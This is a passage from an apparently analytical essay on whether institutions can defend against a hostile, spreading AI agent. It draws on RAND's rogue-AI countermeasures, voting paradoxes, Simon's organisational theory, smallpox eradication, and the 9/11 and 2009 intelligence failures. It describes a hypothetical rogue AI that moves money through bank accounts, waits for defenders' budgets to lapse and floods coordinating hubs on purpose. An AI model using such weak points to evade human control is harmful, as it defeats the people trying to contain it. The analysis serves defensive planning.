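If no agent has such a lead, the order of arrival matters less, because the joint team can use the same model that drives a hostile agent, or one about as good, to draft plans and check accounts. The sequence argument is then mainly a reason for defenders to hurry. Critics would still have to show that the model does something essential as an agent that it cannot do as a service, so their case again depends on speed and integration.

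The hardest case is an emergency that nobody has prepared for. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers a rogue AI that has already spread around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe. Two of the paper's three options are a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse and a global internet shutdown. The third is specialized "tool AI", which comes in two speculative forms, according to *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?*, an article about the study. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves and compete with the rogue AI for computing resources, though a superior opponent might outmaneuver them. A "hunter-killer" AI would find and eliminate the rogue AI, but would need a dangerous degree of autonomy.

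A hunter-killer program, which pursues an adaptive opponent through other people's computers, has to choose many of its own steps, so it is effectively an agent even if it is called a tool. People could still choose its target, limit the networks it may enter and set a date on which it must stop. An institution would then still set the goal, as long as the program actually stopped.

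## Can an institution hold a goal and keep to it for years?

A security agency that sends a program after a rogue AI has to decide that the AI is hostile and that the pursuit is lawful. A year later, it has to decide whether the pursuit is still worthwhile. The people who make these decisions disagree, change jobs and retire. "The agency wants to stop the AI" may therefore mean only that some of its present staff want to, in which case the goal might last only as long as those people stay and agree.

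### Three officials and a freeze

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit think that some groups have goals of their own. According to Moen's *Eliminating Group Agency* (2021), they count a group as an agent if people can best explain its behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires that it acts on rationally. This test resembles the measure used to score the cheese-seeking mouse. A group that contradicts itself does badly on it, and majority voting can make a group contradict itself even if every member is consistent.

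Suppose three officials run the joint team in the invented case. The team may freeze the suspect accounts if and only if the system behind them is hostile and the freeze is lawful.

| | Is the system hostile? | Is a freeze lawful? | Freeze the accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Official B | Yes | No | No |
| Official C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

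In separate majority votes, the team agrees that each of the two conditions holds but rejects the action that follows from them. List and Pettit (2002) call this a discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Legal scholars had already found the same problem in courts with several judges.

A better way of counting votes would not help. List and Pettit prove that no voting rule can guarantee group judgments that are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them, if the rule accepts every consistent combination of individual views, treats all members alike and treats all questions alike. In the example of the three officials, "the system is hostile", "a freeze is lawful" and "these are not both true" each get two votes. A rule that treats all officials alike and all questions alike must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. The team contradicts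 itself if it accepts them, and also if it rejects them, because it would then deny each condition while holding that both are true.

The team can escape by giving up one of the requirements, and each escape has a price.

| Procedure | Result for the freeze | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss until the views line up | If the bank's file convinces C that the system is hostile, A and C outvote B | It takes time and may fail |
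| Let one official decide | A would order it, B and C would not | The team may lose what the other two know |
| Vote only on the conditions | It goes ahead | Two of the three officials oppose it |
| Vote only on the freeze | It does not go ahead | The vote leaves open which condition failed |
| Require a large majority | The team decides nothing | The accounts stay open in the meantime |

The last procedure guarantees consistency if the required majority is larger than (*k* − 1)/*k*, where *k* is the number of questions. With three questions, the majority must be larger than two-thirds, so all three officials would have to agree.

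Moen reports that List and Pettit prefer to treat the questions unequally, for example by voting only on the conditions. Voting this way suits a security agency fairly well, because a court can review the conditions and a new officer can see from the file why the team acted. But if the team added a third condition, such as tolerable harm to innocent customers, it could order a freeze that all three officials opposed, because each doubted a different condition.

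The same three opinions lead to a freeze under one procedure and no freeze under another. List and Pettit take this as a reason to say that the group has judgments of its own, which nobody could work out from the members' opinions alone.

Moen objects that officials can anticipate the procedure and vote strategically. Suppose the team votes only on the conditions, and B cares mainly about preventing the freeze. B believes that the system is hostile but votes that it is not. The first condition now fails by two votes to one, which prevents the freeze. C could do the same by voting that the freeze is unlawful. According to Moen, the members' preferences then control the outcome, and talk of a group agent hides this.

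B's vote also leaves a false record, which lists the system as harmless although two of the three officials think it is hostile. A fraud desk that consults the file next month may relax its checks. An honest refusal would have done less damage. The trick works only if B has a good idea of how the others will vote, and it becomes harder if officials must give written evidence for each answer. Moen doubts that groups can reliably make honesty the better strategy, so the risk remains, but it justifies auditing the votes more than giving up on institutions.

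For defenders, the philosophers' disagreement matters mainly because the team's goal has to survive when members leave. Moen contrasts group agents with Michael Bratman's "shared agency", in which several people hold the same intention but no separate group agent does. If three officials share an intention only in this way, it is lost when they leave unless they pass it on. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, draws a similar contrast between List and Pettit's account and the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how people come to act together.

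List and Pettit give an example of how earlier decisions can bind a group. A political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defense. When it has to decide in September whether to cut other spending, those votes limit what it can consistently choose. The joint team might likewise resolve in January to keep the agent out of the bank, and in June never to freeze more than two hundred accounts at once. When the agent turns up in September with five hundred accounts, the team has to revise one of its decisions or find another method, and it can do so sensibly only if somebody remembers both decisions.

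### How agencies stray from their mandates

An agency with a consistent file may still do something other than its job. In 1934 and 1935, Herbert Simon studied the playgrounds of Milwaukee, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the objectives and did not appear to be competing for power, yet they argued constantly about whether to spend money on maintenance or on supervisors. Simon explains that the public works administrator thought of a playground as a green oasis in a gray city, while the recreation administrator thought of it as a place where children could play with adult guidance (*Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, 1978). Neither could calculate how much an extra dollar would achieve in either use.

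When people cannot connect their daily actions to an organization's goal, they judge those actions by a smaller goal that they can connect them to. Simon calls this subgoal identification. Their choice of smaller goal depends on their knowledge, experience and surroundings, and sometimes on their self-interest. Simon and a colleague later asked executives to identify the main problem in a written business case. Sales and accounting executives mostly found a sales problem, and manufacturing executives found a problem of internal organization.

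An agency ordered to protect banks from hostile AI has the same difficulty. Its staff cannot tell from day to day how much safer the banks are, but they can count suspended accounts and closed cases. By those counts, the abuse team in the hypothetical attack did well when it suspended a dozen accounts and closed its ticket.

Simon did not think such people were foolish, because they cannot know all their options or calculate all the consequences, a condition he calls bounded rationality. They therefore "satisfice", meaning they search until they find an option that meets their current aspirations. These aspirations rise when good options are plentiful and fall when such options are scarce. So an agency that loses to the agent every month could come to see a two-day delay as a success, without anyone deciding to lower the aim.

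Governments have the same problem on a larger scale. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, rejects the idea that a government is a single rational decision-maker and applies three models to the US blockade of Cuba in 1962:

- In the rational policy model, the government compares its options and picks the one that best serves its aims.
- In the organizational process model, large organizations follow their routines, and leaders can choose only among the things those organizations know how to do.
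- In the bureaucratic politics model, officials with different interests and unequal influence bargain, and the resulting policy may be one that none of them wanted.

The Soviet deployment in Cuba is a good example of routine. It depended on secrecy, but Soviet crews laid out missile sites much as they did at home, and US analysts recognized the pattern in aerial photographs. This is much easier to explain as crews following their manuals than as the choice of a single rational planner.

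Bargaining could do similar damage to the joint team. If the bank wants to freeze at most 50 accounts and the police want to freeze 350, they may settle on 200. That number would reflect their relative influence, and might be too few accounts to stop the agent but still too many for the bank's customers.

Allison's models are disputed. Bendor and Hammond criticized the models themselves in *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992), and Bernstein argued in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that even the revised 1999 edition of Allison's book failed to explain the crisis. But the second and third models are useful for predicting where an agency may fail to carry out its mandate. Before relying on an agency, it makes sense to ask what its staff already do by habit and who has to agree before they do anything else.

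### What carries a goal from one generation of staff to the next

Routines also help an institution keep its goal, because people follow them even when nobody is thinking about it. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) quotes Simon's definition of an organization as a pattern of communication and relations that gives its members many of their goals and assumptions. A new investigator learns what counts as a problem from forms, colleagues and weekly meetings. This is how an aim can outlive the people who first chose it, although a bad subgoal survives in the same way.

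A statute is probably the most durable way to commit an institution to a goal. If a law orders an agency to track hostile AI systems, a director who loses interest cannot simply drop the work. But laws tend to state aims in general terms, and an agency can neglect a duty for years without formally abandoning it. The budget is a better guide to what will happen. Legislatures often renew it every year, so the goal's supporters have to win the same argument each time.

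Career paths matter because long investigations depend on people who know the case. If an investigator who spends three years on one quiet case loses every promotion to a colleague who closes fifty small ones, the agency will soon run out of investigators willing to work long cases. Doctrine, the written account of how an organization does its work, lets a successor start with the lessons of earlier cases. It can also preserve methods that the adversary has learned to evade, so agencies need exercises to test whether the doctrine still works and whether staff can follow it.

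Ordinary employment also gives institutions some flexibility. Simon asks why firms hire people when they could contract for specific work. One reason is that an employer who hires a secretary doesn't yet know which letters will need typing, and the secretary doesn't much mind which they are. A bounded task for an AI service resembles a contract for specific work, because somebody has to state the job first. A salaried officer, by contrast, can turn to a threat that nobody had thought of when the agency hired them.

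### Smallpox, 1959 to 1980

The eradication of smallpox is perhaps the best example of an institution keeping to a goal for decades. The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted the goal in 1959 but provided little money for it, and progress was slow. In 1966 the assembly approved, with only two votes more than it needed, an intensified program with its own budget of about $2.4 million a year. When the program started in 1967, smallpox was still endemic in 31 countries and infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year.

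At first, many countries relied on mass vaccination and aimed to reach at least 80% of the population. In late 1966, a team in eastern Nigeria that was short of vaccine instead searched for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them. This stopped the outbreak, although much of the population remained unvaccinated. The method, called surveillance and containment, became central to the program. The program's managers also began to judge progress by the number of cases instead of vaccinations. In Simon's terms, reducing cases was a subgoal that stayed close to the real goal, since a country could vaccinate millions of people and still have smallpox.

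The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. The eradication program kept searching because its rules required at least two years without a case before experts could certify a region free of the disease. The World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980. Staff had spent more than two years looking for something that was no longer there, and defenders would have to do the same kind of work during a hostile agent's quiet periods.

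Smallpox was unusually well suited to eradication. It had no animal host, its rash was easy to recognize, and one vaccination protected people for years. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign during the Cold War. Like the Apollo engineers, the campaign's staff faced no opponent that changed its plans in response to theirs. The campaign is therefore strong evidence that an institution can keep to a goal for years, but weaker evidence that it can do so against an opponent trying to wear it down.

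### Preparedness between outbreaks

Funding for pandemic preparedness has followed a different pattern, often called a cycle of panic and neglect. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US Congress raised the main federal preparedness grants for states and large cities to about $940 million for 2002. By 2019 the grants had fallen to about $675 million, roughly half the 2002 amount after inflation, though no single year's cut looked like a decision to abandon preparedness.

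Emergency funding has been even less steady. In December 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Congress approved about $5.4 billion. In February 2016, the White House asked for $1.9 billion to fight the Zika virus. While Congress debated the request, the administration moved $589 million from other programs to start the Zika response. Most of that money was left over from Ebola and had been meant for finishing that response. Congress approved $1.1 billion for Zika in September, more than seven months after the request.

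In 2018 the White House merged the health security office it had set up after Ebola into another unit. The following year, the US health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, in which a new influenza virus spread from China. Officials found that money and supplies were short and that agencies were confused about who was in charge, but COVID-19 arrived within months, before anyone had fixed much.

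Preparedness had a mandate throughout, in the form of laws, agencies and plans for pandemics. Unlike the smallpox program, though, it had no number that everyone could check and no point at which the work would end. A quiet year brought the smallpox program closer to success, but in preparedness it might mean either that the measures worked or that no dangerous virus had appeared, so legislators can easily conclude that the money would do more good elsewhere.

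Defense against hostile AI resembles preparedness more than smallpox eradication, because somebody can always build another agent and the work has no natural end. Unlike a virus, a hostile agent could also follow the news and wait for the budget to lapse. Cheap AI services would help a little, since a weekly search that costs almost nothing is unlikely to be cut. But someone would still have to pay the investigators who act on the results.

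Institutions can therefore persist in a goal, often better than individuals can, if they protect the work from shifts in their own priorities. A legislature could fund the work for several years at a time, and agencies could promote people for continuing to work on cases that have gone quiet. The joint team could also copy the smallpox program's waiting period and decide at the outset how many months must pass without a new sign before it closes a case. Searches would then continue by default until that period ended, and anyone who wanted to stop sooner would have to justify it.

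Goal-directedness is less certain. A team can choose actions that serve its aim if it votes by a known procedure, keeps honest records and measures something close to what it wants. It will do worse if it can count only closed tickets and suspended accounts, which may well be the case in the first years of defending against hostile AI.

Integration is the weakest of the three functions. The division of labor that lets an institution handle difficult work also gives each department its own idea of the problem, as in Milwaukee. The smallpox campaign needed only modest integration because it fought one disease with one main tool. The invented agent works through a cloud provider, a bank and a laboratory supplier, so stopping it would take more. Before September 2001, US intelligence agencies had mandates, money and experienced staff for pursuing terrorists, but they failed to put together what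 they knew.

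## Why did agencies fail to combine what they knew before September 11?

On September 11, 2001, nineteen members of al Qaeda hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. US agencies had known about two of the hijackers for about twenty months. The 9/11 Commission, a bipartisan panel, and the internal inspectors general of the CIA and the Justice Department later traced who had held each fact and where it stopped. They found that information often stopped with someone who had read it but was busy with other work.

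### Two men with US visas

In late 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, learned that several suspected terrorists would soon travel to Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia. It had three of their first names, Nawaf, Salem and Khalid. According to the 9/11 Commission's *From Threat to Threat* (2004), a chapter of its final report, the CIA identified Khalid as Khalid al-Mihdhar and followed him from Yemen to Kuala Lumpur, where he met several other Arabs on January 5, 2000. Three days later, three of the men flew to Bangkok. CIA officers there learned of the trip too late and lost them. On January 14, the head of the CIA's al Qaeda unit was still telling his superiors that officials were tracking the men.

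The CIA knew in January that Mihdhar had a US visa. In early March, officers in Bangkok reported that one of his companions, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles on January 15. Mihdhar had taken the same flight. The CIA put neither man on the State Department's watchlist of suspected terrorists, and the Commission concluded that the agency had not told the FBI about the visa or the flight.

Between January and March 2000, 50 to 60 people read at least one of six cables about the men's travel, according to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005), so unread reports do not explain the failure. On January 5, an FBI officer on loan to the CIA drafted a message to tell the FBI. Nobody sent it, apparently because it needed editing or was in the wrong format. The same day, a colleague cabled several CIA offices that the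 FBI already had the information. The inspector general could not establish whether this was true and found no sign that anyone had checked.

In January 2001, an informant looked at a photograph from Kuala Lumpur and recognized Khallad, an al Qaeda leader who had helped direct the bombing of the US warship *Cole* three months earlier. Mihdhar was now a known associate of a bomber, but the CIA did not resume its search for him. The FBI agents investigating the *Cole* attack learned of the identification only after September 11.

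On June 11, 2001, the agencies came close to combining what they knew. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* describes a meeting where an FBI analyst showed FBI agents in New York three photographs from Kuala Lumpur. The agents asked why the men in them had been followed. The analyst knew little and thought she could not share the NSA reports she had found. A CIA analyst in the room knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight, but nobody asked him about them and he did not volunteer the information. Mihdhar, who had left the United States the year before, obtained a new visa two days after the meeting and flew to New York on July 4.

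The agencies eventually made the connection through a side project. A CIA official on loan to the FBI had asked another FBI analyst to reread the Kuala Lumpur files in her free time. On August 21 she found the cable about Hazmi's flight, which was over 17 months old, and understood it at once. Hazmi and Mihdhar were on the watchlist by August 24, but they were already in the country. The request to find Mihdhar went to the New York office marked "routine", which gave the office 30 days to act. The office assigned it to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and who sent an inquiry to Los Angeles on September 11.

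### A theory from Phoenix

In July 2001 Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, wrote a memo about the number of people under investigation who were studying aviation in Arizona. He suspected that Osama bin Laden, al Qaeda's leader, was sending students to American aviation schools. He wanted the FBI to contact the schools, ask other intelligence agencies what they knew and seek access to students' visa records.

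The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005) traces how the memo moved through the FBI. Williams dated it July 10, but his office did not enter it in the FBI's computer system until July 27. At headquarters, it went to an analyst who thought it belonged to the bin Laden unit. An analyst in that unit agreed to take it over, and on August 7 the first analyst closed the request because her chief wanted requests closed promptly. The second analyst attached a to-do list to her copy and emailed the memo to a colleague in a field office, who found it interesting but did not reply. More urgent cases then took up the second analyst's time.

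In New York, an agent on the squad that handled bin Laden cases read the memo in August and thought its theory was faulty. He did not call Williams, because the recommendations were for headquarters to handle. A secretary closed New York's copy of the request in March 2002.

The Commission does not think prompt action on the memo would have uncovered the plot. Williams was worried about bombs and sabotage, and did not have suicide pilots in mind. But if headquarters had taken the memo seriously, it might have reacted differently to the next case.

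### A student pilot in Minnesota

On August 15, 2001, the FBI's Minneapolis office opened an investigation of Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. He had $32,000 in the bank and couldn't plausibly explain it. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa.

The FBI agents in Minneapolis wanted to search Moussaoui's laptop. They doubted that they had enough evidence of a crime for an ordinary warrant, so they tried the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a 1978 law under which a special court can approve searches of foreign powers and their agents. France supplied a link between Moussaoui and Ibn al-Khattab, a rebel leader in Chechnya. FBI headquarters did not think this made Moussaoui the agent of a foreign power, and its lawyers declined to apply. When a Minneapolis supervisor said he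 was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center, a headquarters agent told him that this was not going to happen.

On August 23, CIA director George Tenet received a briefing about Moussaoui titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He regarded the case as the FBI's and did not raise it with the FBI or the White House. The Commission found no evidence that the FBI's acting director or its head of counterterrorism heard about Moussaoui before September 11.

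Two further facts would have got the agents their warrant. British intelligence learned on September 13 that Moussaoui had attended an al Qaeda camp in Afghanistan. Ahmed Ressam, a convicted terrorist already cooperating with US investigators, recognized Moussaoui from the camps, but the FBI learned this only after the attacks.

### The wall, and what people took it for

The best-known explanation for these failures is "the wall" between intelligence and criminal investigations. Courts had interpreted FISA to require that the main purpose of a search be foreign intelligence, so officials worried that prosecutors would use FISA to get around ordinary warrants. In 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures for passing intelligence to prosecutors.

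The procedures required sharing, but the 9/11 Commission describes how people applied them more restrictively than they were written. A Justice Department office made itself the sole gatekeeper for information sharing, a role the procedures did not give it. The FBI's deputy director warned agents that sharing too much could end their careers. Agents came to believe they could not share FISA information with colleagues on criminal cases, and later that they could not share any intelligence with them. Reviews in 1999, 2000 and 2001 all found that sharing was not happening.

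In late August 2001, one of the *Cole* agents offered to help look for Mihdhar. The analyst handling the search replied that the wall barred him from helping because he worked on criminal cases. She had misunderstood the rules. The existing *Cole* investigation covered Mihdhar, and the NSA had approved sharing its information with the agent. As a result, the FBI left the search to a novice even though experienced investigators wanted to do it.

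Secrecy caused problems even where the wall played no part. The informant who recognized Khallad worked jointly for the CIA and the FBI, but he spoke a language that the FBI agent there did not understand, and the CIA officer usually didn't translate. The identification went into internal CIA reports that the FBI agent could not see. In July 2001 the White House arranged a threat briefing for domestic agencies, but their representatives understood that they could not send warnings to their field offices. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary that she could pass on and never got one.

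The FBI's computers also made it harder to share information. The case system did not alert employees when somebody sent them a request, and most people named on a memo had to search for their own names to find it. Analysts often depended on personal contacts to see files.

Career incentives and budgets favored work other than counterterrorism. In 2000 the FBI had twice as many agents on drug cases as on counterterrorism, two years after naming national and economic security its top priority. Its head of counterterrorism later wished he had had 500 analysts on bin Laden instead of two. The CIA's inspector general found that managers had moved money out of counterterrorism programs while asking Congress for more.

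### Nobody's case

All these obstacles together do not explain why the CIA stopped looking for Mihdhar in January 2000, when it needed nobody's permission to continue. No one decided to end the search, and the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight* argues that the more convincing explanation is that nobody was in charge of the case. James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's operations, said that everyone involved was responsible for making it work. The head of the al Qaeda unit did not think it was his job to direct what others did.

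The NSA saw itself as a service for other agencies and waited for requests. If anyone had asked it about "Nawaf", its analysts could have found his surname in their own database. With his full name, the State Department would have found that it had issued him a visa in the same Saudi city as Mihdhar, on almost the same day. The Commission compares the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests while no attending physician looks after the patient.

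Declaring a goal did little to help the agencies combine what they knew. In December 1998, Tenet wrote to his senior staff that "we are at war" with al Qaeda and that he wanted no resources spared. The NSA's director thought the memo applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for everyone else because they believed they were already doing all they could. The CIA's inspector general found that the interagency group set up to write a common plan soon turned to day-to-day operations, and that no such plan existed by September 2001.

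In *Spying Blind*, the political scientist Amy Zegart counts 23 opportunities to disrupt the plot that the CIA and FBI missed. A timeline in the book lists 11 for the CIA, which leaves 12 for the FBI. Zegart argues that individual incompetence cannot explain such a record. Leaders knew about the threat and the need for reform in the 1990s, but the agencies resisted change, politicians and officials had little to gain from forcing it, and power in the federal government was too scattered.

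The Commission lists ten opportunities, but the exact number depends on what one counts as an opportunity and matters less than the pattern. Some of those named in the CIA inspector general's findings dispute the facts. In the CIA's *Joint Response to OIG Report* (2005), seventeen officers claimed that they had found serious problems with almost every charge they could check. The CIA's director also declined to set up the disciplinary board that the inspector general had recommended, according to a later CIA statement reproduced by Small Wars Journal. The officers were defending their own records, but the Commission's separate investigation supports the main story about Mihdhar and Hazmi.

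### The weeks when it worked

In December 1999, the same agencies did share what they knew, under the same laws and with the same bad computers. Jordan had arrested 16 people planning attacks around the new year. On December 14, US customs inspectors caught Ressam as he drove off a ferry from Canada with explosives in his car.

A White House group under Richard Clarke, the government's counterterrorism coordinator, met daily. FBI officials, who normally shared almost nothing, briefed it in person. The national security adviser recalled that the officials found it hard to withhold information in front of cabinet members. The FBI requested an unprecedented number of special wiretaps, and information reached local police and airport managers who had never seen such material.

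This is good evidence that agencies could cooperate despite the wall and the computers, but weaker evidence that cooperation stopped attacks at home. The inspector who picked out Ressam credited her training and experience, and the Commission thinks the national alert played no role. The effort also did not last. Once the new year had passed quietly, the FBI went back to withholding written reports. The head of the CIA's al Qaeda unit suggested that his overworked staff may have slackened after the alert, at about the time they lost track of Mihdhar.

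Public attention had also helped in 1999, because the evening news covered Ressam's arrest for days. In the summer of 2001 the warnings were at least as alarming, but nearly all of them were secret and most were about threats overseas.

### Would anyone have seen it coming?

Hindsight makes the plot in these files look obvious, an effect that Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor, warned about. She distinguished signals, which point to the coming attack, from noise, the mass of irrelevant or misleading information around them. The Commission quotes her as writing that "a signal is always crystal clear" after the event, but before it the same signal fits several explanations.

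Agencies faced plenty of noise in 2001. Clarke estimated that the government had received tens of thousands of terrorist threats, and probably hundreds of thousands. Many Middle Eastern students with no bad intentions learned to fly in the United States because the schools there were cheap and good.

In 1978, the political scientist Richard Betts went further and argued that intelligence failures are inevitable. Remedies for one failure tend to encourage another. If analysts warn more readily, they miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and officials eventually stop listening. Officials may also ignore a correct warning because it conflicts with their plans.

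This defense works well for the Phoenix memo, whose author had a different plot in mind, but less well for Mihdhar. Officials could have put him on a watchlist without foreseeing hijacked airliners. In December 1999, less than a month before he landed in Kuala Lumpur, the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had reminded every field office of the duty to list suspected terrorists, so somebody only had to act on that reminder.

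The Commission also argues that analysts could do something about noise. Since Pearl Harbor, they had developed a method, which was to imagine how an enemy might attack, list the signs that would reveal the attack, look for those signs, and prepare defenses. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never did this for aircraft used as weapons. If it had, its list might have included a suspected extremist who wanted to fly large jets.

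A better search for Mihdhar and Hazmi might have stopped the attacks. The Commission believes that the FBI could have detained both men in August and that their arrest might have derailed the plan. But it thinks that watchlisting alone probably would not have stopped the attacks, since neither man was a pilot and al Qaeda had coped when other operatives failed to enter the country.

### The reforms

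Congress loosened the FISA rules within weeks of the attacks, and a court decision in 2002 removed most of what remained of the wall. In 2003 the government set up a center to analyze terrorist threats, but it had no authority over operations. The 9/11 Commission complained about this and wanted analysis and planning in one place.

The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004 partly did this. Until then, the director of the CIA had also led the intelligence agencies as a group, without controlling most of their money. The act gave the job of leading the group to a new Director of National Intelligence, who prepares a joint budget. But without the consent of an agency's head, the new director could move at most $150 million a year out of that agency, and no more than 5% of its intelligence budget. The director also did not command other agencies' operations.

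The act also gave a legal basis to the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines terrorism intelligence from all agencies. The center can plan across the government and assign tasks to agencies, but it cannot direct how they carry them out. It could therefore hold the overall goal and the combined intelligence, while other agencies kept control of the people who would act on them.

### Christmas Day, 2009

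Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a young Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit on December 25, 2009, with explosives sewn into his underwear. The device burned but did not explode, and passengers overpowered him.

The previous month, his father had told the US embassy in Nigeria that he feared his son had fallen in with extremists in Yemen. Embassy staff reported this to Washington, and the report reached the National Counterterrorism Center. Because of a misspelled name, State Department officials at first believed the son had no US visa, when he did. Intelligence agencies also had indications that al Qaeda's branch in Yemen was working with a Nigerian and wanted to strike the United States.

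In May 2010, the Senate Intelligence Committee reported 14 points of failure, some of which resembled those of 2001. The CIA did not circulate some key reports until after the attempt, and some FBI analysts could not open all the relevant material. But analysts at the new center and the CIA also failed to connect the father's warning with the reports from Yemen, even though they had enough information in their own databases to do so. A CIA search on the name was too narrow to find the key reports, and analysts were concentrating on threats to Americans in Yemen rather than in the United States. The committee concluded that the center was not organized well enough for its mission, and that no agency considered itself responsible for tracking every terrorist threat.

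Access to information does not seem to be enough to ensure that anyone combines it. The reforms had given many more people the pieces, but each could still assume that somebody else was putting them together. In 2010 the center set up a "Pursuit Group" to follow up leads that did not yet amount to a case, which at least made someone responsible for them.

Support for the structure has since weakened. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced plans to cut her office's staff by more than 40% and to move the work of its centers for cyber threats and for weapons proliferation and biosecurity into other units. The office still existed in October 2026. Congress created both the office and the counterterrorism center by law, so a president can shrink them but not abolish them. An integrated AI adversary might well combine cyber and biological attacks, and the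 2025 plan removed the separate centers for both fields.

### What could bounded AI have caught?

The missed connection that a machine could most plausibly have caught involved Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks. From April 2001 the CIA analyzed reports about an unidentified plotter known as "Mukhtar". In June it learned that Mohammed was recruiting people to go to the United States. On August 28 a cable reported that Mohammed's nickname was Mukhtar, but nobody connected it to the earlier reports. The CIA had assigned his case to a branch that caught fugitives and did no analysis. An automated service that compared the names and aliases in each new cable with those in earlier cables could have made the match in seconds.

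Other failures divide less neatly:

| Failure | What a bounded search could have done | What somebody still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Nawaf", January 2000 | Find his surname and his visa | Allow one search across NSA and State Department records |
| The cable about Hazmi's flight, March 2000 | Notice that he was not on the watchlist and draft the entry | Look for him in Los Angeles |
| The New York meeting, June 2001 | List every report on Mihdhar | Decide that the *Cole* agents could see it |
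| The Phoenix memo and Moussaoui, August 2001 | Notice flight training and Khattab's name in both files | Judge what the match meant |
| The search for Mihdhar, August 2001 | Check public records, since he used his real name | Make it urgent |
| Abdulmutallab, 2009 | Correct the spelling and connect the reports | Chase the lead to the end |

The Phoenix memo shows why finding the same name in two places is not enough. Williams had mentioned seeing a picture of Khattab on a suspect's wall, and the French had linked Moussaoui to Khattab. But the analyst who took over the memo knew Khattab's name and saw it as a reason for doubt, because Khattab did not take orders from bin Laden. A machine that pointed out the overlap might only have confirmed her view that these were Chechen matters.

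More matching also produces more false matches. Suppose that agencies receive 100,000 warnings in a year, of which ten are real, and that an AI service catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Analysts then get about 1,010 flags, roughly 99% of them false. That is far fewer than 100,000, but somebody must still follow up each one and have the authority to make other agencies help. A current AI service could do much of the reading and draft the inquiries. But it could not have made the FBI treat Mihdhar as urgent, or made the CIA keep looking for him after Bangkok, unless an official had given it that task and acted on the results.

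## What does it cost many institutions to act as one?

The agencies that held pieces of information about the September 11 plot at least answered to one president. A defensive coalition, meaning several institutions that act together against one threat, has nobody in charge of all its members. In the invented case, the joint team's officer cannot order the bank to open its files or the cloud provider to suspend an account. The members have to contact each other, agree and hand over the work, which takes time and loses information.

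### Links, queues and handoffs

If *n* bodies all deal with each other directly, they form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The provider, the bank, the supplier and the police make 6 pairs. Twelve bodies make 66, and forty make 780. Each pair needs a contact person on both sides, a safe way to exchange files and usually an agreement about who may see them.

A hub cuts the number of links to *n* − 1, or 39 for forty institutions, but every report then waits in the same office, and everything stops if that office closes for the night. Suppose the office can handle six reports an hour. In the simplest model of a queue, where reports arrive at random and take varying amounts of work, if *a* reports arrive per hour, each spends an average of 1/(6 − *a*) hours there. That is 20 minutes at three reports an hour, one hour at five, and two hours at five and a half. A hub can therefore work well in exercises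 but fall behind during an attack, and a hostile agent could overload it on purpose with a burst of petty thefts.

A handoff passes information or a decision from one person or body to another. In the invented case, the clerk's suspicion about the shell company might go in turn to a manager, a company lawyer, the police, an analyst, the joint team's officer, the bank's head office and finally the fraud desk. If the crucial fact has a 90% chance of surviving each of these seven handoffs, the fraud desk has a 0.9⁷, or about 48%, chance of learning it.

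This calculation assumes that handoffs fail independently and that a lost fact never resurfaces. Under those assumptions, cutting the chain to three handoffs raises the chance that the message arrives to 73%, as does sending it by two separate seven-step routes. Raising the reliability of each handoff from 90% to 98% increases that chance to 87%. AI services could help make handoffs more reliable, because they can attach the whole file where a busy person would write two lines.

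The formulas leave out the members' reasons for not cooperating. Their aims may differ. For example, the bank wants the thefts to stop tonight, while the police may want to watch the accounts for another month and may have secret reasons they can't share with the bank. Fear of liability also makes members cautious, because a bank that freezes the wrong accounts may have to compensate the customers.

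The more members who can veto an action, the less likely it is to happen, and the chance falls quickly. If any of twelve members can block a freeze, and each independently has a 95% chance of approving it, the freeze goes ahead 54% of the time. With forty members, it goes ahead 13% of the time.

Institutions can also free ride on one another. Suppose that tracing the agent would cost one bank $100,000 but save it and eleven other banks $50,000 each. Together the banks would gain $500,000, but a bank that paid alone would lose $50,000, so each has a reason to wait for another to do it.

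### Volunteers against a worm

Coalitions have still beaten, or at least contained, some difficult opponents. Conficker, a worm (a program that spreads between computers by itself), infected millions of Windows machines from November 2008 on. Every day the infected machines tried to contact 250 random-looking web addresses. The worm's unknown author could send them new instructions by registering just one of those addresses.

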